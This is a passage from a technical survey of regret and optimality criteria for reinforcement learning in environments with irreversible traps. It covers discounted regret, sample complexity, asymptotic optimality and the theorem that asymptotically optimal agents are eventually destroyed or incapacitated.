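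The agent can always unlock the higher reward, but checking for it means going without reward for as long as the agent has already been earning reward. If it keeps checking, its average reward in the plain environment repeatedly falls to 1/2 or less. If it stops, it misses the reward of 2 in some other environment. So no policy reaches the best long-run average in every environment. This cannot happen in a finite communicating MDP, because the average length of the trip back is bounded.

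*Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) proves a similar lower bound for a more applied problem, dividing limited resources among arriving requests when decisions also change the state of the system. It gives two distributions of requests and shows that every policy chosen without knowing the distribution has regret of at least a constant times $T-1$ under one of them.

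### A safe place to wait

Even an agent with a safe option to use while it learns cannot keep regret from the start small in every environment. Suppose a third action keeps the agent in front of the doors and gives a reward of 0. The agent knows that this action is safe and can use it as often as it likes.

Waiting gives the same result in $M_L$ and $M_R$, so an agent learns nothing about the doors by waiting. Let $p$ be the probability that it ever takes the left door and $q$ the probability that it ever takes the right one. These are again the same in both MDPs, and $p + q \le 1$. The agent's expected reward is at most $p(T-1)$ in $M_L$ and at most $q(T-1)$ in $M_R$, because leaving later means less time in Heaven. The two amounts add up to at most $T-1$, so the earlier lower bound still holds.

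A better-paid safe option limits the loss but does not remove it. Suppose waiting gives a reward of $w$ per step, with $w$ less than 1. An agent that takes a door at step $t$ earns $2w(t-1) + (T-t)$ in the two MDPs together. This changes at a constant rate with $t$, so the best plan is to leave at once or never. In one of the MDPs, start-state regret is therefore at least

$$\min\Big\{(1-w)\,T,\ \frac{T+1}{2}\Big\}.$$

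At $w = 0.9$ and $T = 10{,}000$, an agent that waits forever earns 9,000 in both MDPs and has a start-state regret of 1,000. An agent that picks a door at random earns 4,999.5 on average and has a start-state regret of 5,000.5. The order reverses under current-state regret, which is 1,000 for the agent that waits, because it could still reach Heaven at every step, and 1 for the agent that picks a door, even when it ends up in Hell.

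Some research on constrained MDPs, in which the agent must also respect a safety limit, assumes that the agent knows a fully safe policy. But Plaut and colleagues point out that this work also periodically returns the agent to the start. With such resets, an agent that chose Hell could try the other door in the next round.

### Arguments for and against the forgiving benchmark

In response to the two doors, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proposes a different standard, which follows the agent's own history and counts the decisions that differ from those of an agent that knows the environment. Choosing the wrong door then counts as one error instead of the loss of all future reward. Hutter calls this "fairer" in a sense, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. Current-state regret uses a similarly lenient benchmark.

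*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* mentions, as a detail, that one might weight each error by the expected future reward it loses. This weighting matters in the two-door example because the wrong door loses all future reward, so the weighted count would again be about $T$.

A practical advantage of the forgiving benchmark is that algorithms can meet it. If every algorithm has linear start-state regret in the worst case, checking whether worst-case regret is sublinear cannot distinguish one algorithm from another. The forgiving benchmark also isolates how well an agent acts in its current situation. Suppose Hell has two actions that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. For an agent there, start-state regret is about $0.8T$ if it learns to use the better action and about $0.9T$ if it always uses the worse one. Both grow linearly, but current-state regret grows linearly only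 for the agent that fails to learn.

Another argument for measuring regret from the current state is that past losses cannot be undone. An agent in Hell cannot recover the reward it lost at the door, so comparing its results with Heaven does not help it choose its next action. This is correct for an agent that is already in Hell. But people also use regret bounds to choose an algorithm before the run begins, when the loss has not yet happened.

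The argument from fairness also has a gap, because it applies only to mistakes made for lack of information, while $g^*(s_t)$ falls after any mistake that leads into a trap, including one the agent could easily have avoided. In the earlier environment with states $A$ and $z$, an agent that knew every probability and took the exit anyway had a current-state regret of $-0.1$. A benchmark that made allowance only for ignorance would have to depend on what the agent knew when it chose.

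The main counterargument is that the user cares about the outcome. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a robotic vehicle, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards. The passengers are still harmed, even if no better action was available once the car had crashed.

An agent can have small current-state regret because it has learned to act well, or because it has reached a state where its actions no longer matter, for example by destroying everything of value. A proof that this regret is small therefore guarantees very little about the agent's behavior.

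Ryabko and Hutter propose an even weaker standard for environments with irreversible mistakes. They consider the best long-run average reward the agent can still secure after each possible history, and define the worst-case optimal value as the lowest of these. For the two doors this value is 0, because one possible history leads to Hell, and every policy achieves that value. If the worst history leads to a trap where the best action gives a reward of 0.2, an agent meets the standard by averaging 0.2, even if it never entered the trap and could be averaging 0.9.

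The impossibility result shows that no algorithm can guarantee reaching Heaven. On balance, that is a good reason to study current-state regret. It does little to justify replacing start-state regret when choosing which algorithm to run, because an agent in Hell loses just as much whether or not the score counts the loss.

### What the lower bound does not rule out

The theorem concerns the worst case over a set of environments, for an agent that gets no help and does not know in advance which one it is in. Some agents can still do better than others in a given environment. In $M_L$, an agent that always takes the left door has a start-state regret of 1, and one that always takes the right door has a regret of $T$. The theorem shows only that no agent does well in both $M_L$ and $M_R$.

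Some agents are also worse than others in both environments. When waiting gives a reward of 0, an agent that waits forever earns nothing in either MDP, while one that flips a coin at once earns $(T-1)/2$ on average in each. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so waiting forever is not Pareto-optimal. Without the waiting action, every policy is Pareto-optimal, because any change in $p$ raises the reward in one MDP by exactly the amount it lowers the reward in the other.

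Choosing among Pareto-optimal policies requires judging which environment is more likely. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter gives each environment a positive weight and proves that the policy with the highest weighted average reward is Pareto-optimal. If $M_L$ has weight 0.9, this policy takes the left door. For $T = 10{,}000$, its weighted average start-state regret is 1,000.9, compared with 5,000.5 for a coin flip. Its worst-case regret is 10,000, about twice that of the coin flip, so the choice between them depends on how much one trusts the weights.

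Evidence about the doors can also lower the worst-case regret. Suppose a sign points to the door to Heaven with probability 0.9 in either MDP. An agent that follows the sign has a start-state regret of 1,000.9 in both MDPs, and one that does the opposite has 9,000.1. Regret still grows linearly for both agents, but much more slowly for the one that follows the sign. Both agents have a current-state regret of 1.

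The agent's knowledge must help it tell which choice is better. Suppose the same problem has two rooms, $x$ behind the left door and $y$ behind the right, and the environments differ only in which room gives reward. The transition probabilities are then identical in every environment, so knowing them all does not help the agent. Yu and Heidt's algorithms use knowledge of which states can follow which. Here the agent could learn from that knowledge that its choice is final, but not which room to choose. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* starts from the same impossibility and lets the learner request additional information from outside.

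## Discounted regret and sample-complexity bounds

No algorithm can guarantee small start-state regret in every environment. For discounted reward, however, researchers have proved regret bounds that hold in every finite MDP, including those with traps. These bounds are consistent with the two-door argument because they compare the agent with the best policy from its current state, so entering a trap adds only a limited amount to the regret. That amount depends on which of the three definitions in use is chosen.

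### Three definitions

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest discounted value that any policy achieves from state $s$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so $V^*(s)$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the value of a reward of 1 at every step. Researchers call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, because rewards much more than that many steps away hardly affect the value. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps.

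He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, define regret as

$$D(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V^*(s_t) - V_t(s_t)\big].$$

Here $V_t(s_t)$ is the expected discounted reward the agent will collect from step $t$ onwards, given its history. It accounts for future changes in the agent's policy, so if the agent is about to discover a better action, $V_t(s_t)$ already includes the benefit.

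Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, instead sum $V^*(s_t) - V^{\pi_t}(s_t)$, where $V^{\pi_t}(s_t)$ is what the agent would earn from $s_t$ if it never changed the policy $\pi_t$ it is using at step $t$. They find this more natural because the optimal policy does not change over time. According to Ji and Li, no formal conversion exists between the two versions, but the changing-policy version should be smaller because a learner's policy normally improves. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the difference is at most of order $\sqrt{T/(1-\gamma)^3}$ plus the number of policy switches divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$, so the versions are close for algorithms that rarely switch policy.

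The oldest version, from Liu and Su (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, uses the rewards the agent actually receives:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[(1-\gamma)V^*(s_t) - r_t\big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns a discounted total into an average per step. Liu and Su call this sum the $\gamma$-regret and note that it becomes current-state regret as $\gamma$ approaches 1. On average, the $\gamma$-regret differs from $(1-\gamma)D(T)$ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the two grow at the same rate over long runs.

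Liu and Su justify this measure by the agent's limited time, not by traps. They describe a region with rewards between 0 and 1 and another with rewards between 2 and 3, separated by $N$ states that each reduce the agent's total reward by 1. An agent with no more than $N$ steps left should stay where it is, but a benchmark based on long-run averages penalizes it for not reaching the richer region. A smaller $\gamma$ gives a benchmark suited to a shorter run, but $\gamma$ also determines how much of a permanent loss the regret includes.

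### What entering a trap adds

In the earlier environment with states $A$ and $z$, the best policy earns 0.9 per step in $A$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, $V^*(A) = 0.9/0.01 = 90$ and $V^*(z) = 0$.

To calculate the changing-policy version, let

$$\Delta_\gamma(s,a) = V^*(s) - r(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')$$

be the value lost by choosing $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. In $A$, the second action loses $90 - 0.8 - 0.99 \times 90 = 0.1$, and the third loses $90 - 1 - 0 = 89$. The agent's shortfall at any step is the expected discounted sum of its present and future losses:

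$$V^*(s_t) - V_t(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Delta_\gamma(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\Big],$$

where the expectation is conditional on the history up to step $t$. A loss at step $u$ therefore counts in full at step $u$, with weight $\gamma$ at the step before, $\gamma^2$ at the step before that, and so on back to step 1. The weights add up to $(1-\gamma^u)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 at the first step and close to 100 after a few hundred steps.

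The safe learner tries the second action about 207 times in 10,000 steps. If every trial had the full weight, its regret would be

$$207 \times 0.1 \times 100 = 2{,}070.$$

Trials near the start have less weight, which lowers the total by at most 990, so it is between about 1,080 and 2,070. With frozen policies, each trial adds $90 - 80 = 10$ because the frozen policy would use the second action forever, and the total is again about 2,070.

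The table compares the same five ways of acting as before, for $T = 10{,}000$.

| Behaviour | Expected reward | Changing policy | Frozen policy | Rewards received |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always take the first action | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn which of the first two actions is better | about 8,979 | 1,080 to 2,070 | about 2,070 | about 21 |
| Always take the second action | 8,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
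| Take the first action 5,000 times, then the third | 4,501 | 8,900 | 89 | −0.1 |
| Take the third action at once | 1 | 89 | 89 | −0.1 |

An agent that goes straight to $z$ has a regret of 89 in both value-based versions. This is less than a tenth of the learner's regret, although the learner earns nearly 9,000 times as much reward. After the first step, the best possible value and the agent's value are both 0, so the agent's regret stays at 89 however long the run lasts. The learner's regret keeps growing with $\ln T$.

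An agent that leaves at step 5,001 has a regret of 89 with frozen policies but 8,900 with the changing policy, because its future exit then also lowers $V_t$ at earlier steps. This is the opposite of what Ji and Li expect for learners that improve. It also reverses the order of the two agents that enter the trap, since the one that leaves later earns 4,500 more reward but has 100 times as much regret.

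The value-based versions do have two advantages over current-state regret. They are never negative, so entering a trap cannot score better than acting optimally. They also partly reflect how bad the trap is. If $z$ gave a reward of 0.85 per step, the loss from entering it would be $90 - 1 - 0.99 \times 85 = 4.85$ instead of 89, whereas current-state regret is $-0.1$ in both cases. In effect, discounted regret counts only the reward lost over roughly the next 100 steps.

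Discounting can also make the benchmark enter a trap. In the three-state loop described earlier, always taking the risky shortcut is optimal at $\gamma = 0.99$, so an agent that does this has a discounted regret of 0. An agent that circles safely falls short of the benchmark by nearly 17 at every step, or about 167,500 over 10,000 steps. Yet the safe agent earns almost twice as much reward as the risky one over those steps. The short effective horizon causes this reversal, not the use of the current state as the benchmark's starting point.

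### Why the bounds do not need connected states

UCBVI-γ, an algorithm by He and colleagues, keeps an optimistic estimate of the reward available from each state. Their proof shows why the agent does not need a way back from every state. The outline below omits random noise and smaller terms.

1. The estimate $\hat V_t(s)$ starts at the maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and falls as data arrive. With high probability it never falls below $V^*(s)$. Regret is therefore at most the total excess $E = \sum_t [\hat V_t(s_t) - V_t(s_t)]$, the amount by which the estimates exceed what the agent really earns.
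2. The estimate for the chosen action consists of its reward, a bonus for uncertainty, and $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state. The agent's own value consists of the same reward and $\gamma$ times its own value in the next state. Subtracting one from the other leaves the bonus plus $\gamma$ times the excess in the next state.
3. The next state is where the agent will be at step $t+1$, so its excess is the next term of the same sum. Adding up the whole run gives $E \le B + \gamma E$, where $B$ is the sum of the bonuses. Therefore $E \le B/(1-\gamma)$.
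4. The bonus for an action in a given state shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the sum of $1/\sqrt{n}$ over a run of $T$ steps is at most about $2\sqrt{SAT}$. States that the agent never visits add nothing.

None of these steps requires the agent to reach or return to a particular state. When the agent moves from $A$ to $z$, the proof continues from $z$, where the agent only has to learn the rewards and transitions there. A benchmark that stayed at $V^*(A)$ would add 90 at every later step, and learning in $z$ would not reduce this.

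For large $T$ and $SA$ at least of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the resulting bound is of order $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$, up to logarithmic factors. He and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Their difficult environments consist of $S$ pairs of states arranged in a ring, where in each pair one action is very slightly better than the others. The agent can always travel round the ring, so these environments contain no traps. Since the upper bound holds in every finite MDP, adding traps cannot make the worst case much worse.

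Raising $\gamma$ enough to count the full loss from a trap makes the regret bound too weak to guarantee anything. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 1 - 1/T = 0.9999$, $V^*(A)$ rises to 9,000, and entering $z$ at once adds 8,999 to the regret, exactly the agent's start-state regret. But the bound is then of order $\sqrt{SA}\,T^2$, and no agent can have a regret above $T/(1-\gamma) = T^2$ anyway.

### One algorithm for discounted and average reward

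*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* gives the strongest bounds so far for both Liu and Su's $\gamma$-regret and average-reward regret, with one algorithm, FOCUS. Like UCBVI-γ, FOCUS is optimistic. It differs mainly in that it fully recalculates its estimates, instead of making one small update, whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles. It also keeps its highest and lowest value estimates within a chosen number $H$ of each other.

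For discounted reward, if $H$ is at least the range of $V^*$ over all states, the $\gamma$-regret is with high probability at most of order

$$\sqrt{SA\,\mathrm{Var}} + \Gamma H S A,$$

again ignoring logarithmic factors. $\mathrm{Var}$ adds up, over the run, how uncertain the value of the next state was at each step, and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one choice. The choice $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is always large enough, so the user does not need to know anything about how the states connect.

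When every transition is deterministic, $\mathrm{Var}$ is zero and the bound hardly grows with $T$. This is the case in both two-door MDPs, $M_L$ and $M_R$, where every agent has a $\gamma$-regret of exactly $\gamma$, all from the first step. The bound therefore holds in both MDPs, even though no algorithm has small start-state regret in both.

The average-reward bound has the same form but requires the MDP to be weakly communicating. The proof sets $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ and uses the inequality

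$$\text{average-reward regret} \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,T \times (\text{range of } V^*) \;+\; \gamma\text{-regret}.$$

With this $\gamma$, the first term on the right is the range of $V^*$. In a weakly communicating MDP, this range is at most twice the difference between the highest and lowest optimal bias, for every $\gamma$. The agent can get from a poor state to a good one, so it loses only a limited amount of reward by starting in the poor one. The first term therefore does not grow with $T$, and a good bound on $\gamma$-regret gives a good bound on average-reward regret.

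With a trap, the range of $V^*$ has no such limit. In the environment with $A$ and $z$, the range is $0.9/(1-\gamma)$, so the first term is $0.9T$, or 9,000 for $T = 10{,}000$. This is almost exactly the reward an agent loses by going straight to $z$. The bound on $\gamma$-regret therefore still holds, but it no longer limits start-state regret.

### Counting the steps on which the agent does badly

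An older kind of guarantee limits how often the agent does badly instead of how much reward it loses. Sham Kakade introduced it in 2003 as the sample complexity of exploration. It counts the steps, over an infinite run, at which

$$V^*(s_t) - V_t(s_t) > \varepsilon.$$

A guarantee states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this count is at most $N(\varepsilon, \delta)$. Liu and Su point out that this bound may not be very informative about a run of only $T$ steps, since an agent could act optimally for all $T$ steps and make its mistakes later.

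R-MAX, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, is a classic example. It treats an action as unknown in a given state until the agent has tried that action there $m$ times, and it plans as if every unknown action gave the maximum reward forever. The agent therefore either earns close to the best possible reward or soon learns something new. Ji and Li list the sample complexity of R-MAX as on the order of $S^2A/\big((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^3\big)$. This bound does not depend on whether the agent can return from every state.

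In the environment with $A$ and $z$, R-MAX always enters the trap. It assumes that an unknown action in $A$ has a value of 100. Once the first action is known, its planned value is at most $0.9 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99.9$, so the algorithm tries every unknown action before it chooses a known one. It therefore takes the third action within $2m+1$ steps. In $z$, both $V^*$ and $V_t$ are 0 whatever the algorithm does, so the count stops increasing and is at most $2m+1$. R-MAX meets its guarantee even though it earns nothing for the rest of the run.

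An agent that enters the trap later has a higher count, up to a limit. Suppose an agent takes the first action until it leaves at step $u$. Its shortfall $k$ steps before leaving is $89 \times 0.99^k$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an agent that leaves at once has a count of 1. The shortfall exceeds $\varepsilon$ only for $k$ from 0 to 446, so the count is at most 447, even if the agent spends a million steps in $z$ after leaving.

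Ji and Li mention that some papers also use frozen policies for this count. In that version, every trial of the second action counts, because its shortfall is 10. The safe learner's count is about 207 after 10,000 steps and rises without limit as the learner keeps trying the second action. The agent that goes straight to $z$ still has a count of 1.

The count also ignores the size of each shortfall above $\varepsilon$. He and colleagues observe that an algorithm with a few large shortfalls can have a low sample complexity but high regret, while one with many moderate shortfalls can have the reverse. A bound on the count does imply one on regret, since each counted step adds at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ and each other step at most $\varepsilon$:

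$$D(T) \le \frac{N(\varepsilon,\delta)}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon T.$$

For R-MAX, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives regret of order $T^{3/4}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for algorithms designed to minimize regret. Converting the sample-complexity bound into a regret bound still leaves out the reward lost by entering a trap, because both measures compare the agent with the best policy from its current state.

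He and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of guarantee ensures that an agent learns a good policy, because it may enter bad states in its first few steps and have no restart to get it out. They regard this as a fundamental limitation of learning from a single run with discounted reward. Moulin and Neu (2023), in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming*, question the value of minimising this kind of regret at all, unless assumptions about the MDP rule out such traps.

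Moulin and Neu instead evaluate the agent's policy from the initial state at every step, wherever the agent is. In the example, a policy of taking the third action has an average discounted reward of $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$ per step from $A$, compared with 0.9 for the best policy. An agent that keeps this policy for 10,000 steps has a regret of $0.89 \times 10{,}000 = 8{,}900$, close to its start-state regret. To make small regret achievable under this definition, they give the agent a reset action that returns it to the initial state. Their algorithm uses this action with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so $z$ is no longer a trap. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that enters $z$ leaves after about 100 steps on average.

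## Asymptotic optimality and the pressure to try dangerous actions

Regret bounds limit how much an agent loses, and sample-complexity bounds limit how often it errs. Such bounds may not exist in very general environments, so some researchers require only asymptotic optimality, which means that the agent acts optimally in the long run. This standard also compares the agent with the best it could do given its own past, so an agent that has entered a trap can still meet it. In a broad class of environments, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it keeps trying actions that may destroy it.

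### Two definitions

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, drop the assumption that the environment is an MDP. In their setting, the next observation and reward can depend on the entire history of actions, observations and rewards, and no situation has to occur twice. Let $h_{<t}$ be the history before step $t$, and let $\gamma_k$ be the weight of the reward at step $k$. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is

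$$V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k.$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without this division, every value would shrink to 0 as $t$ grew, and all policies would look equally good in the limit. With the usual weights $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$, the normalized value is the discounted value defined earlier multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The optimal value $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy achieves after the same history.

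A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first $n$ steps tends to 0 as $n$ grows. The weak version allows serious errors forever, provided the fraction of time they take up tends to 0. Lattimore and Hutter study deterministic environments. In random environments, the limits must hold with probability 1.

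Both definitions resemble the discounted criteria for MDPs. Weak asymptotic optimality means that the sum of the gaps grows more slowly than $T$. This sum is the changing-policy version of discounted regret, up to the factor $1-\gamma$. Strong asymptotic optimality means that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ on only finitely many steps. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this form to connect strong asymptotic optimality to sample-complexity guarantees, which also bound the number of such steps.

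In the earlier environment with states $A$ and $z$, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that takes the exit at once has a gap of $0.9 - 0.01 = 0.89$ at the first step and 0 at every later step, so it passes the strong test. A learner that stays in $A$ and, by a fixed rule, checks the second action at ever longer intervals has a gap of at least $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$ at every check, so it passes the weak test but fails the strong one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example, in which an agent chooses the worse of two actions at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its undiscounted regret grows only logarithmically, but its gap does not converge to 0.

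### Why an agent in a trap counts as optimal

The history $h_{<t}$ in $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})$ includes the agent's own decision to enter the trap. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent would count as optimal even if it deliberately entered an inescapable "hell", because from then on its policy would do as well as the optimal one. They regretted this but thought it was unavoidable when learning in environments with traps, and noted that sample-complexity guarantees for finite MDPs have the same problem.

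Later work makes the same point. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that an agent that destroys itself on the first step is asymptotically optimal but not very useful. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, advises treating the criterion with some skepticism. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* calls this a well-known flaw, traces it to Kakade's 2003 work, and gives it as one reason researchers usually assume that agents can return from every state.

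Kosoy describes a version of regret with the same effect for tasks divided into episodes. In each episode, it compares the agent with one that has the same past but acts optimally from the start of that episode. Once the agent has entered a trap, the comparison agent also starts every later episode in the trap.

A stricter definition could require the gap to be small at every step, including the first. The agent that exits at once would then fail, because its initial gap is 0.89. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* defines such a class of policies but acknowledges that a learner may not know enough at the start to belong to it. Asymptotic optimality constrains the gap only in the limit, so it permits early errors made in ignorance, including the decision to enter a trap.

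One could instead require the gap to vanish on all histories, not only those the agent produces. This is a much stronger property, which Hutter had earlier called "self-optimising". It does not penalise entering a trap either, because after any history that ends in the trap, the agent is still compared with the best it could do from inside the trap.

### Which agents satisfy the criterion

Asymptotic optimality does not penalize an agent for entering a trap, but it is still hard to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter prove three negative results about deterministic policies in the class of all deterministic computable environments, meaning those that a computer program can simulate.

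- No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, for any computable choice of the weights $\gamma_k$.
- No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
- With the weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal.

The proof for strong optimality uses an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. A second environment can be identical up to that time and afterwards give a reward of 1 for "down", but only after a long unbroken run of it. The policy never makes such a run, so it never discovers the reward. For the result on computable policies, the environment runs a copy of the policy and gives a reward of 1 only for actions that the policy would not choose. In the last case, the distance the agent looks ahead grows in proportion to its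 age. The difficulty is the same as in Ryabko and Hutter's example, where checking for a hidden reward takes as long as the agent has lived so far.

Under geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal, although no computer could run it. It usually acts as if the true environment were the first one in a list that fits its history, but at each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it begins a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. Later agents also handle random environments. The three best known assign a probability to each possible environment and update these probabilities as they learn.

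- Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to these probabilities, acts optimally for it for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that its expected gap tends to 0, which they call asymptotic optimality in mean. They also show that it is not strongly optimal and leave open whether it is weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues describe it as such.
- BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that shrinks over time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a theorem by Lattimore that it is weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$.
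- Inq, introduced by Cohen and colleagues, explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. It is strongly optimal if its effective horizon stays bounded. This is consistent with the negative result because Inq acts at random. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores infinitely often, even though the probability tends to 0.

### The destruction-or-incapacitation theorem

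All three agents keep exploring, which is dangerous in an environment with traps. Leike and colleagues warned that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case one contains hidden treasure. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of this warning for the class of all computable environments, including random ones, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

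They make one assumption about the true environment $\mu$, which they call No Heaven: with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) < 1.$$

The agent's value therefore never approaches 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. Individual rewards of 1 can still occur infinitely often.

The theorem states that if $\mu$ satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or "becomes inaccessible". An event is accessible infinitely often if a situation keeps recurring in which the same $k$-step plan would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, for some fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon > 0$. A computer program must be able to recognise the situation and carry out the plan. If no such situation and plan exist, the event becomes inaccessible.

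The main step of the proof shows that the agent never permanently stops trying anything. Suppose the agent can press a button at any time and has a positive probability of pressing it exactly $n-1$ times in total.

1. Imagine another environment, $\nu_n$, that is identical to $\mu$ until the $n$th press. From that press on, it gives a reward of 1 at every step.
2. The agent cannot distinguish $\nu_n$ from $\mu$ before the $n$th press. It therefore has the same positive probability of stopping after $n-1$ presses in $\nu_n$.
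3. If it stops, the optimal value in $\nu_n$ is 1 at every later step, because one more press would bring the maximum reward forever. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap does not tend to 0.
4. Since $\nu_n$ is computable, it belongs to the class, and the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal after all.

The agent must therefore press the button infinitely often. In their Try Everything Lemma, Cohen and colleagues prove the same for any computable plan of any finite length, started from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

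Now suppose each press has a one per cent chance of destroying the agent. It survives 100 presses with probability 0.37 and 500 presses with probability below 0.01. It keeps pressing for as long as it survives, so it is certain to be destroyed eventually.

The agent may have to look for the treasure even if it thinks the treasure is unlikely. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether jumping from high enough would let them fly. They thought this improbable and never tried it, but worried about missing an enormous opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent that kept getting the chance to jump would have to jump.

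In the environment with $A$ and $z$, the agent can enter $z$ at any step while it is in $A$, and entering $z$ is the only way to leave $A$. Entering $z$ therefore cannot become inaccessible before the agent has done it, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent enters $z$ with probability 1, although it could earn 0.9 per step forever by staying in $A$. The theorem does not bound when this happens, so the agent might leave at step 10 or at step ten billion.

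For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem that requires the dangerous situation to recur on a positive fraction of all steps. If the button works only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a weakly optimal agent may ignore it forever, but a strongly optimal agent cannot. The exit from $A$ is available at every step, so the weak criterion also forces the agent into $z$. The proof also works here for optimality in mean, because if the agent had a positive probability of staying in $A$ forever, its expected gap would not tend to 0 in an environment where the exit led to the maximum reward.

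Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in trap-free MDPs fall into traps in environments that have them. Kosoy attributes this to the algorithms' random exploration, which eventually leads them into every trap they encounter. Cohen and colleagues consider their own result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. The agent only has to do as well as possible from its current state, and even this leads to its destruction or incapacitation.

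They also ran a simulation on a 10 by 10 grid, where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all explored until they fell into traps. Over 20 runs, they earned less reward on average than Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor who knows where the traps are. The agents planned only six steps ahead and used approximations, so the simulation illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. It does show that agents can fall into traps early, which a theorem about infinite time cannot establish.

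### What "incapacitated" means

When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible. They argue that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction would have lost most normal abilities, since even a pen gives a person such a means. They accept that the word "incapacitated" does not suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

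The formal condition also covers some harmless outcomes. An agent might move to a region that gives a reward of 0.95 per step and contains nothing dangerous. The agent's destruction is then inaccessible, but few people would call the agent incapacitated.

The danger can also fade over time. Suppose a press at step $t$ destroys the agent with probability $1/(t+1)^2$, and nothing else can. An agent that presses at every step survives forever with probability

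$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\Big) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

In the runs where the agent survives, destruction counts as inaccessible because no fixed $\varepsilon$ works for infinitely many steps, even though every press was dangerous. The either-or conclusion is a theorem, but the claim that both outcomes are bad also depends on a judgement that a capable agent in the real world would always retain some way to destroy itself, which seems plausible for a robot or an autopilot.

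The theorem does not depend on any particular definition of destruction. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Cohen and colleagues also suggest letting a person read the history and decide whether destruction has occurred.

### How much depends on the assumptions

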